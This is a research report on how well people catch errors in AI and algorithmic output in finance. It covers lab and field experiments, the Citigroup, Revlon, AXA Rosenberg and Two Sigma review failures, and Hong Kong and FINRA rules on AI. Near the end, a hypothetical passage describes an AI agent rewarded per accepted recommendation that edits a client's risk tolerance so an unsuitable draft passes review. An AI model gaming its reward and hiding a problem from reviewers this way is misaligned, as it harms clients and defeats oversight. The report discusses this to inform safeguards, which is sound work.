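Reports of other hiring experiments suggest that people follow AI advice much more often. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first unaided and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, gives a rate far above 55%, but a trade press headline deserves less weight than a published experiment. Part of the gap may also come from the Washington experiment's design, because four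 of the five candidates had equal credentials and participants lost nothing by following the advice. People's tendency to follow or ignore AI advice isn't fixed, so a firm can't look up a single rate for it.

The clearest implication for finance is that warning reviewers about possible bias may not make them more likely to reject an AI's advice. The professionals knew that the generic AI might discriminate and saw how it graded gender and nationality in each pair, but they didn't reject its advice more often than the fair AI's. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

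### When discretion adds value

The case for human discretion is strongest when the person has information that the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 firms that offer trade credit, which lets their customers pay later. A scoring company used a neural network to predict which customers would pay late and to recommend how much credit to allow each one. The researchers randomly gave half the firms a slider for adjusting the recommended credit line "to incorporate your expertise and private information", while the other half saw only the recommendation.

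Lenders who had the slider departed further from the model's recommendations. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, but didn't lend more in total. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13% more than those of the other lenders.

The whole improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones that were on social media, discretion made no measurable difference. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, discretion made repayment worse. Lenders with the slider also saw a larger rise in sales orders, so some may have knowingly taken on bad risks to win business. Those choices would be errors under a model trained to predict late payment, but the lender might not consider them mistakes.

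Unlike most laboratory studies, the experiment had real money at stake, but it has weaknesses. Two months is a short time in lending, the researchers hadn't registered their subgroup analyses in advance, and Costello sits on the scoring company's advisory board. The experiment also compares more discretion with less, since lenders were already departing from the recommendations by 62% on average before they got the slider.

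More recent studies of lending have found similar results. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses. The officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. They added more profit when they used more soft information, which is hard to capture in a database, such as why a business had a bad month. They added less when their own interests diverged from the company's. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers in another field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations.

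*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans approved through the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which is a problem for any firm that plans to automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to its staff.

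The two lending experiments are easier to reconcile if cases can be hard in two different ways. A complicated car loan may be hard because the application contains many interacting facts, all of which are available to the algorithm. A private company with no public profile is hard because the data lack facts that a supplier who talks to its owner every month may know. The retirement account is a simple case, but it is hard in the same way as the private company because the data lack one fact that only the adviser has heard.

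Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, found a similar division of labour in share research. They built an "AI analyst" to predict share prices 12 months ahead from company filings, market data and economic indicators, and compared its predictions with professional analysts' forecasts for the same companies. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), the version of the paper published in 2024 found that the AI did better in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018. The AI did better when a company produced large volumes of public information. Experienced analysts did better when much of a company's value lay in intangibles such as research or a strong team, and when the company was at risk of financial distress.

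The analysts' biases explain little of the AI's lead. After the researchers corrected for biases from incentives and psychology, the analysts won 46.5% of the comparisons, about one percentage point more than before.

Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's produced better forecasts than the AI alone and avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. Cao and colleagues fed the analysts' forecasts into the model, which calculated how much weight to give them. No analyst reviewed the AI's output, although people often cite this kind of result in favour of human review. The result is good evidence that analysts have knowledge the model lacks, but it doesn't measure how well they would catch the model's mistakes. If anything, it suggests collecting what the person knows before the AI produces its answer. An adviser who enters the planned withdrawal in the client's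 record after the phone call has a better chance of stopping the bad recommendation than one who must remember it when the draft appears.

### What else moves the detection rate

Reviewers get little reward for doubting an accurate AI, but participants in Belton and colleagues' experiment didn't face this problem. Three of the five decisions they reviewed were wrong, so about 96% of the challenges from participants who saw only the data were justified. In the worked example with a 2% defect rate, only 20% of challenges were justified. An adviser whose challenges were usually mistaken would probably catch a smaller share of errors over time, so detection rates from experiments with many AI errors are probably optimistic.

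In the pooled experiments, the type of participant, such as expert or layperson, made no significant difference to how well people and AI worked together, but whether people were better than the AI at the task made a large difference. An adviser with 20 years' experience may be much better than the tool at judging how a nervous client will react to a loss, but much worse at estimating how often a given mix of funds has lost 30%, so his overrides deserve more trust on the first question than on the second.

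Incentives can undermine a review even when the reviewer knows enough to do it well. In the car-lending experiment, the gap between people and the algorithm was widest around approval thresholds where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Paying them for good results didn't fix their choices in that study's experiment. They stood to gain by following the AI, but they never learned how their earlier picks had turned out, and several complained about the lack of feedback.

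There is less evidence on whether people should form their own view before seeing the AI's output. Committing to a view first should reduce anchoring, but it may also make people resist good advice. For example, an adviser who has written down "30% to 50% in shares" might reject a sound recommendation of 60%. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants to state which characteristics they valued before showing them any recommendation, then displayed those preferences back to them. This might be one reason the professionals followed the AI so rarely, but there is no way to tell because no participant skipped that step.

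Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test time pressure, but the credit experiment gives a hint about which checks reviewers would drop first. Spotting false data took one comparison, while noticing that the algorithm had ignored a £280,000 income meant weighing the whole application. A reviewer with fifteen seconds can still make some comparisons, but will probably not weigh the case as a whole, which is most of the suitability check.

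How far these findings apply to letters drafted by a language model is uncertain, because the lending, credit and share-price experiments tested people with scores, yes-or-no decisions and forecasts. A letter that gives fluent reasons for its recommendation resembles the explanations that lowered detection in the credit experiment, and could well have the same effect. However, people and AI did relatively better together when they created open-ended content than when they chose from fixed options, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An adviser who rewrites the letter is creating content, but one who can only click "approve" or "reject" is choosing from fixed options, a type of task in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

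### From the laboratory to the licensed adviser

Licensed advisers have far more to lose than anyone in these experiments. The bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' study earned an average of €4.40 from their choices, whereas an adviser who approves unsuitable advice could face a complaint or lose his job or licence. Those risks might make him more careful, but they might also make him more likely to defer to the tool, if he expects his firm to forgive a mistake he made by following it more readily than one he made by overruling it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because the participants didn't face these risks.

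The experiments also take only minutes, with participants judging five credit decisions or 12 pairs of applicants, whereas an adviser may review 40 drafts a day for years. Boredom should make the adviser catch a smaller share of errors over time, but he may also learn where the tool tends to go wrong, which nobody can do in five cases.

Most laboratory tasks also put all the relevant information on the screen, so that the experimenter can control what participants know. Participants can't ring the applicant to find out more, which removes the advantage that seemed to matter most in the lending studies. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well advisers who talk to their clients catch AI errors, but they are a fairer guide to advisers who work only from the file.

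Field experiments avoid some of these problems. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to study whether customers benefit when people and AI produce investment advice together rather than AI alone. Customer benefit is closer to what an investor cares about than accuracy on bird photographs. It also depends on more than whether the banker catches errors, since customers may treat advice differently when they know a person was involved.

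Errors are harder to identify outside the laboratory. An experimenter knows which credit decisions are wrong because she designed them, and a lender finds out within months who has paid. A firm that gives investment advice often has no such answers to check its reviewers against, unless it plants known errors among the drafts. If an adviser approves a move to 80% in shares for a client whose mortgage falls due in two years, nobody may notice the mistake until then. If share prices have risen by that time, the client may never learn that the advice was unsuitable, and the firm will record the review as successful.

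## Where has human review failed in financial firms?

Some failed reviews become known because the loss is too large to hide, or because a regulator or court can require an explanation. Two of the best-documented cases come from the Citigroup banking group, and neither involved AI. Two more come from the investment managers AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma, which used quantitative models to choose investments. Some models of that kind would meet the OECD's definition of AI, though neither failure depended on whether they did. In all four cases, people were in a reviewer's position because they had to notice that a computer was acting, or about to act, on something wrong and stop it.

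### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar order

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London broker-dealer to sell futures on a world share index. A trader there intended to hedge part of the firm's exposure by selling $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction that covers many stocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

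The order-entry screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader made a typing mistake in the order but did check its size. A box on the screen normally showed the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index price. That morning the price feed was down, and the software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the box showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so the figure seemed to confirm the order, and the trader clicked "Execute". A blank box would probably have prompted a second look. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this box.

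A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which no trader could dismiss, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The other 646 were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss all at once without reading them. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the system couldn't find the figure. Someone who scrolled through all 40 screens would not have found the total, although hundreds of lines about oversized orders would have been a strong clue.

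The pop-up offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose the second. (To override here means to dismiss a warning, which is nearly the opposite of a reviewer's override.) The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth 248 billion dollars. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box, which correctly gave the total value of the remaining orders as about 196 billion dollars, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

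The warnings appeared at 08:56, and the first orders reached the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most. Reading the warnings at one per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes. The trader's response to the final box is harder to explain, because that box contained one short table with the right number in it. But the trader had already "confirmed" the size once and dismissed one box, and may well have assumed the next was a formality.

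The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, and it started selling straight away. The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually monitored external clients' orders. This desk received 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million, and didn't escalate any of them. When European share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the staff's own monitoring system showed that all the alerts came from a single desk and trader.

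Another team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07, while checking the firm's risk system to make sure that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a position of about plus $1.1 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The earlier check had reused the trader's own entry. This one worked because a separate system calculated the position from the trades themselves, and the trader already knew roughly what it should be.

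By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about $100 million a minute. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and other investors who sold during the dip would have received less for their shares.

The two regulators fined the firm a total of 61.6 million pounds, after 30% discounts for settling. The firm did not dispute the FCA's findings. It was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Both regulators treated the typing mistake as the immediate cause and held the firm responsible for letting it reach the market. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such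 a block would have prevented the incident.

Eleven days later the firm added a hard block at 4 billion dollars. The block would have stopped the 444-billion-dollar basket, but its limit is 69 times the 58-million-dollar sale the trader intended. If someone mistyped a sale of that size as 3 billion dollars, the block would not stop the order, and the firm might again depend on a trader reading a warning.

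Other safeguards had weakened. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident. Separately, the Prudential Regulation Authority found that equity derivatives traders changed a cap on order value 985 times in about a year without the approval that the firm's policy required.

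The firm had also lost 2.7 million dollars in May 2018, after staff missed an alert about one half of a matched purchase and sale. The monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in order. The firm's review recommended ranking them by value. Four years later, the warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the pop-up that the trader dismissed.

### Three people approved the Revlon payment

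Citibank, Citigroup's main US bank, mistakenly paid out hundreds of millions of dollars on 11 August 2020, even though it required three signatures. Requiring more signatures is a common response to this kind of error. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) how the mistake happened.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which meant collecting payments from Revlon and passing them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and for convenience Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. It did not intend to repay the loan itself, which wasn't due for another three years.

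The bank's software made this simple payment awkward to enter. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to record the loan as fully repaid and direct the principal, about 894 million dollars, to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. Because most payments were meant for outsiders, the software sent money out unless the user overrode that default. As a result, the correct entry and the mistaken one both looked like a full repayment and differed only in where the principal would go.

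Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered the payment, his team manager at Wipro checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. They had instructions to keep the principal inside the bank, but all three passed an entry that sent it to the lenders. Revlon's money for the interest had arrived at 4:54 p.m., and the payments went out about an hour later.

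The three reviewers checked the same entry in the same program, so all three could miss a mistake caused by misunderstanding how it worked. Each may also have checked less carefully because two others were checking. If the program had shown the total about to leave the bank next to the much smaller sum Revlon had sent, any one of them would probably have noticed the mistake.

Extra reviewers help much less if they miss the same errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors. If three such reviewers miss errors independently, all three will miss an error only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But suppose 30% of errors can't be detected from the information on the reviewers' screens. Each reviewer then catches 60 of every 70 detectable errors. Three reviewers would together catch nearly all of the detectable errors but still miss the other 30%. The firm would triple its reviewing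 costs to reduce missed errors from 40% to about 30%, whereas giving one reviewer a different source of information might make the remaining errors detectable.

For the same reason, a supervisor and a compliance officer who also signed off wouldn't find the missing mortgage if they and the adviser all worked from the client's record.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about 385 million dollars agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than 500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Revlon seemed deeply insolvent and its debt was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so keeping the payment gave these lenders three to five times what they could have got by selling the debt.

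In February 2021 a trial court let these lenders keep the money, under a New York rule that protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit overturned the decision in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020), 28 months after the mistaken payment, which had taken about an hour to approve.

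### AXA Rosenberg hid an error its staff had found

People at AXA Rosenberg caught a coding error in the firm's investment model, but clients still lost money. The firm invested for institutions, using a computer model that its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, had created. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, used those estimates to choose a mix of shares. The error changed the scale of the figures that passed between them. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reports that the model therefore significantly under-represented "common-factor" risks, which affect many shares at once, such as a slump in one industry. If an optimiser receives too low an estimate of a risk, it will let a portfolio take on too much of it.

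Rosenberg learned of the error in June 2009. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011), he told others to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. Clients were already complaining about poor returns, but the firm blamed other factors and told them the model was controlling risk correctly. When the board discussed the model's performance in October, Rosenberg denied that the model contained any significant errors.

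Axa Rosenberg's chief executive learned of the coding error only in November, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays $242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up*. In a later letter to clients, the firm said it had fixed the error between September and November. It disclosed the error to the SEC's staff in late March 2010, after learning that they were about to examine the firm, and to its clients in April.

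The SEC found that the error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, an average of roughly $360,000 per portfolio. Some of this loss came from the delay in fixing the error. The firm repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

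In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the board had causal power because it could have ordered a correction, but it lacked epistemic access because it relied on the model's creator to tell it whether the model worked. The staff who knew about the error had epistemic access but lacked causal power, because the man telling them to keep quiet had significant authority throughout the organisation. The board needed someone who could read the code and report to the directors without going through Rosenberg.

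Clients' complaints are supposed to be a last chance for human review, but these clients couldn't inspect the model and could see only their returns. Those might have been poor for many reasons, so the clients had little basis for rejecting the firm's explanation. A customer who complains about an AI tool's advice would face the same difficulty if the firm's answer came from the people responsible for the tool.

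Staff who know about a concealed error also need a reason to speak up. The SEC took no action against one senior executive at AXA Rosenberg because he cooperated. That may encourage others to talk to the regulator, but clients may already have lost money by then.

### Two Sigma controlled the code and left the settings open

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion in assets, controlled changes to only part of what determined its models' trades. The firm kept the model code in a secure file that only its engineers could update, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. But it kept some models' parameters, the numbers the code uses when it runs, in a separate database that staff could edit without approval. The code might, for example, tell a model to buy more of a share when a certain signal rises, while a parameter sets how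 much more.

Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm didn't deal with it until August 2023, according to the SEC's announcement, *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities* (Newsfile). Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* reports that employees had also warned senior management. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that materially affected 14 live trading models. He or people who reported to him had developed all 14, so some of the people best placed to notice the changes were probably his subordinates.

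The changes cost some clients about $165 million and earned others more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses during the SEC's investigation. In January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). In September 2025 an indictment accused the former employee of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The indictment also alleges that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones when Two Sigma discovered what he was doing, according to the law firm Foley.

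The altered models' gains exceeded their losses by at least 235 million dollars, so total profit would have been a poor warning sign. To notice the harm, a reviewer would have had to compare results client by client, or compare each model's trades with the strategy the firm had approved.

Testing before launch has the same weakness if people can change the tool afterwards. Suppose the retirement adviser's firm approves its tool with a limit of 60% in shares for clients close to retirement, and stores the limit in a settings file. If someone later raised the limit to 90%, the change wouldn't appear in a record of code changes. With a language model, the settings include instructions in ordinary English, which someone with no programming skills can rewrite. After either kind of change, the adviser who reviews each letter would be relying on tests of an earlier version of the tool.

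### Why published cases miss most failures

None of these cases involves a letter, research note or credit decision drafted by a language model. Published cases are also a poor guide to how often staff pass on wrong AI output, because most such errors would leave much less evidence than these cases did.

Citigroup's mistaken sales coincided with falling prices across Europe. Revlon's lenders received full repayment of a loan that was trading at a fraction of its face value. AXA Rosenberg's error affected hundreds of portfolios, yet the firm kept it from clients for ten months. If an adviser approves a letter with an unsuitable recommendation, the client may just have a disappointing year. Even if she complains, the firm can compensate her privately, and neither may know that an AI tool wrote a bad recommendation.

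Enforcement is also slow. Regulators fined Citigroup two years after the trading incident, and the SEC acted against Two Sigma almost six years after employees identified the weakness. At that pace, a failure in 2025 might not appear in a regulator's notice until 2027 or 2031. Regulators also tend to classify cases by the duty the firm broke. The notices against Citigroup cite failures of skill, care and risk management, and a future notice about an adviser who approved forty bad letters could use much the same words, so a search of enforcement records for "AI" or "human review" might miss it.

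A short list of public AI cases would be weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors. A firm can learn more from its own near misses, such as a wrong draft that an adviser stopped by chance, if it records them.

### Five causes of failure

The cases overlap, and Citigroup's order alone involved at least two of these causes.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
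| Too many alerts | Citigroup's trader faced 711 warnings in one pop-up, and the monitoring desk received 284 alerts. | One prominent warning about the whole basket |
| Unclear screens | Citigroup's software used −1 for a missing price. Citibank's treated an interest payment as a full repayment. | An error message for missing data, and the total about to leave the bank |
| No authority to stop | Staff at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma knew of problems that their superiors left in place. | A route to someone able to suspend the model |
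| Approvers relying on one another | Three people passed the same Citibank entry. | A different source of information for each reviewer |
| Concealment | AXA Rosenberg hid its error, and an indictment alleges concealment by a Two Sigma employee. | Independent access to code, settings and records of changes |

The causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Adding an alert after a missed error lengthens the list that people already ignore, and adding an approver gives the others one more person to rely on. Training might help a trader read warnings more carefully, but it would have done little at AXA Rosenberg, where people already knew what was wrong.

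The laboratory experiments mostly measure whether people notice an error, not whether anyone acts on it. The formula for the value of a review also assumed that catching a defect prevents the loss. If only some catches lead to action, the firm has to multiply the detection rate by the share that do. In the worked example with a 2% defect rate, advisers caught 60% of the defective drafts. If managers act on only one in three of those catches, the effective rate is 20%. The reviews then save 20,000 dollars per 1,000 drafts, which equals the cost of the advisers' time, before counting sound drafts stopped by mistake.

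## What do securities regulators require when AI shapes advice, research or trades?

Securities regulators rarely require a person to check each piece of AI output before it takes effect. Hong Kong comes closest, for AI that gives clients recommendations, advice or research. In the United States, the European Union and Canada, binding law mostly concerns results, such as suitable advice and properly supervised staff, and regulators address human review of AI mostly in guidance.

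The consequences of skipping a human review depend on the kind of document that calls for it. If a firm breaks a binding rule, the regulator can fine it. If it ignores guidance, it hasn't necessarily broken a rule, but it may have to show that it met the underlying rule some other way. Regulators also publish what their examiners have found at other firms. These findings create no duties, but they are a good guide to what an examiner will ask next.

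The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses brokers and fund managers in Hong Kong. In the US, the SEC regulates investment advisers directly and supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees broker-dealers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national regulators, and the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) coordinate Canada's provincial regulators.

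| Text | Force | Must a person review, and what? | When? | What proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFC circular, 2024 | Guidance on existing duties | Yes: AI recommendations, advice and research for clients | Before the output reaches the user | Records of testing, validation and monitoring |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding | Yes: securities transactions, with or without AI | Often after the trade | Written evidence of the review |
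| FINRA report for 2026 | Observations | Suggested, for generative AI output | Over time | Logs of prompts, outputs and model versions |
| SEC conduct duties | Binding | No reviewer specified | The duty applies when the firm gives advice | General record-keeping rules |
| EU suitability rules and ESMA statement, 2024 | Binding rules, with guidance on AI | No reviewer specified for each output | Checks before and after the AI tool runs | A suitability statement and records of how the firm uses AI |
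| CSA Notice 11-348, 2024 | Guidance | In effect yes, for suitability decisions | Before the firm acts for the client | An explanation of the decision |
| IOSCO toolkit, 2026 | Optional tools for supervisors | Depends on the risk | Depends on the level of human involvement | Answers to a supervisor's questions |

### Hong Kong wants a person to check advice before clients see it

The SFC issued its circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, with immediate effect. MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* says firms were using such models, or could use them, to answer clients' questions, summarise information, write research reports, identify investment signals and generate code. The circular covers licensed firms that offer services using a language model in their regulated business. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the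 use of generative AI* explains that it applies whether the firm built the model, bought it or took it from an open platform.

Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) describes the circular's purpose as guiding firms on how to meet their regulatory obligations. Other law firms describe its contents as requirements. A licensed firm would be unwise to treat them as optional, since the SFC can also revoke its licence.

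The SFC wants safeguards to match the likely harm, but it generally considers it high-risk to use AI to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to investors or clients. The retirement draft falls into this group because it recommends an investment to a client. A research note about a single company would also fall into it, even though the author knows nothing about its readers.

For high-risk uses, a person must review the output for factual accuracy before passing it to the user, according to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024). The aim is to catch hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. This makes good sense for a research note because an invented profit figure could mislead thousands of readers, and an analyst can check the figure against the company's accounts.

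The review that the circular describes does less to protect the client with the mortgage, because the unsuitable draft advice would pass a check for factual accuracy. The advice could still break the SFC's code of conduct, which separately requires a firm to make recommendations that are suitable given what it knows about the client, or would know if it had been diligent. The firm knows about the mortgage because she told her adviser on the phone.

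Firms must also test whether rewording a question without changing its meaning changes a high-risk model's answer. A tester could describe the same client as "retiring in four years" and as "working for another four years". If the tool recommends 50% in shares for one description and 80% for the other, it is unreliable, and an adviser who sees only one draft would never notice.

Debevoise report that firms must keep testing and monitoring high-risk models even if a person reviews the output. They must also validate a model again after any material change to its design, assumptions, inputs, calculations or outputs. That wording is broad enough to cover a change of settings, the kind of change Two Sigma left its staff able to make. If someone at the adviser's firm raised the tool's limit on shares from 60% to 90%, the firm would have to repeat its validation, which it could do only if it noticed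 the change.

When clients use a high-risk model directly, the firm must tell them every time that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong. This disclosure rule and the review requirement together make an investment chatbot hard to run. A client who typed "should I sell my bonds?" would have to wait for a person to read the reply, and much of a chatbot's appeal is that it answers immediately.

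The SFC's guidance requires firms to document their model testing, calibration, validation and continuing review, but Debevoise list no equivalent requirement to record what a reviewer did with a particular draft. A firm could thoroughly document its advice tool yet record only that a reviewer approved the advice to a client. The SFC does not explicitly require training, although it expects the staff responsible for these models to be competent in AI, data science, model risk management and the business.

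Hong Kong's Information Rules are binding and require firms to notify the SFC of significant changes to their business and services. The SFC expects firms that plan high-risk uses of AI to comply with these rules. It also encourages firms to discuss their plans at the design stage, so that before any client relies on the output, the SFC can ask who will review it.

### Where reviewing everything is impractical

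A human in the loop may be impractical for some activities. A&O Shearman give the example of communications surveillance, in which software scans staff messages for signs of misconduct. If a person had to check the software's result for every message, they would be doing the surveillance by hand. The SFC allows some flexibility in such situations on a case-by-case basis.

A firm could, for instance, have staff read every message the software flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because staff who read only flagged messages can catch false alarms but not cases the software missed.

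The review requirement could apply even to surveillance, which is not closely related to investment advice, because the SFC's list of high-risk uses is not exhaustive. A firm must decide for itself whether any other use could seriously harm clients if the output were wrong.

A firm would probably find it harder to persuade the SFC that it could review only a sample of its advice letters. If the tool drafted recommendations for 5,000 clients at once, reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour days for one adviser. That is expensive but possible, because the firm can hire more advisers or send the letters in batches. Reviewing a sample of 250 might reveal a type of mistake the tool makes, but the other 4,750 clients would receive advice that nobody had read. Advice letters also go straight to the clients they could harm, whereas flagged messages go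 to a compliance officer who can look into them before anyone suffers.

The SFC also acknowledged that firms might need time to update their policies and promised a "pragmatic approach" to assessing compliance, according to Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong’s new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models*. The SFC was more cautious about AI agents, warning against over-reliance because people find it hard to supervise and interrupt software that plans its own steps. If an agent gathers the client's data, chooses funds and prepares the orders, an adviser who sees only the finished recommendation can't tell which step went wrong.

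MinterEllison concludes that if wrong information reaches a client, the firm, not the model, is at fault for failing to verify it. This gives firms a reason to review carefully, but it may also tempt them to blame the individual adviser, even if he had fifteen seconds to check each letter.

### FINRA's binding rule covers trades, and its AI advice is optional

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker-dealer to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the securities laws and FINRA's own rules. The firm must have written procedures for a registered principal, a supervisor with a particular qualification, to review its securities transactions and record the review in writing. The principal doesn't have to examine every trade in detail, because FINRA lets firms concentrate on the riskier ones if their method of choosing them is sound.

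This is a binding requirement for human review, and it applies whether or not an AI tool suggested the trade. But the principal often reviews trades after they have gone through. If the retirement adviser worked for a broker-dealer, the principal might see the next morning that a 61-year-old had doubled her holding of shares. He wouldn't know about the mortgage either, but the size of the change would give him a reason to ask while reversing the trades would still cost little. If the firm's filter looked only for very large orders, nobody would question the trade.

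In its June 2024 notice on generative AI (Regulatory Notice 24-09), FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral, so they still apply when a firm uses a language model, whether the firm built the model or bought it. The notice created no new duties.

FINRA went further in its 2026 annual oversight report. Covington's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms’ use of GenAI* (2025) reports that FINRA released it on 9 December 2025 with a new section on generative AI. FINRA describes the report as a resource that gives firms insight into the findings of its regulatory programmes. According to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*, the report creates no new rules, but FINRA's 2026 examinations were to focus on several subjects, including how firms manage AI in practice.

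Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's report is more specific about monitoring than the previous year's. Firms can review prompts, responses and outputs over time, log prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. FINRA also mentions "human-in-the-loop review", with regular checks for errors or bias.

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing here. On IOSCO's scale, a human in the loop has to approve an output before the system acts on it. But FINRA lists the review under continuing monitoring, so a firm might reasonably think that checking a sample of letters each month was enough. In the retirement example, a reviewer could then see the client's letter three weeks after her trades, or not at all.

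DLA Piper (2025) also reads the report flexibly. It concludes that FINRA expects at least some human oversight "and/or" modified quality-control testing to show that a firm's written procedures are reasonably designed, and notes that FINRA introduces its suggestions with the words "may want to consider". On that reading, a broker-dealer could choose thorough testing over individual review, but its principals would still need to review its trades under Rule 3110.

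The logs are the most useful part of FINRA's suggestions. If the client complained two years later, the firm could retrieve the prompt and see that it left out the mortgage. It could then search for other clients whose records lacked planned withdrawals, and check whether an earlier version of the model had produced questions about withdrawals. But the logs record only what the model received and produced, so the firm would need a separate record of the adviser's review.

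FINRA also considers the use of generative AI in supervision, for example to pick the trades that a principal examines. It says that the firm's procedures may then take account of the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. If one language model drafts advice and another selects the drafts for review, the second may overlook the same problems as the first, particularly if both read the same client record.

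FINRA warns of AI agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority, are hard to audit or mishandle sensitive data, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Poorly designed rewards and gaps in an agent's knowledge of the business add to the risk. Suppose a firm rewards an agent for each recommendation a client accepts and lets it update client records. The agent might raise a client's recorded risk tolerance so that its draft recommendation of 80% in shares falls within the firm's limit. An adviser who checked the draft against the record would then find no conflict.

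Possible safeguards include restricting an agent's access, tracking its actions and setting guardrails, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. In this case, the simplest protection would be to let the agent read the client's record but not change it. FINRA asks firms to consider whether they need such controls but doesn't require any of them.

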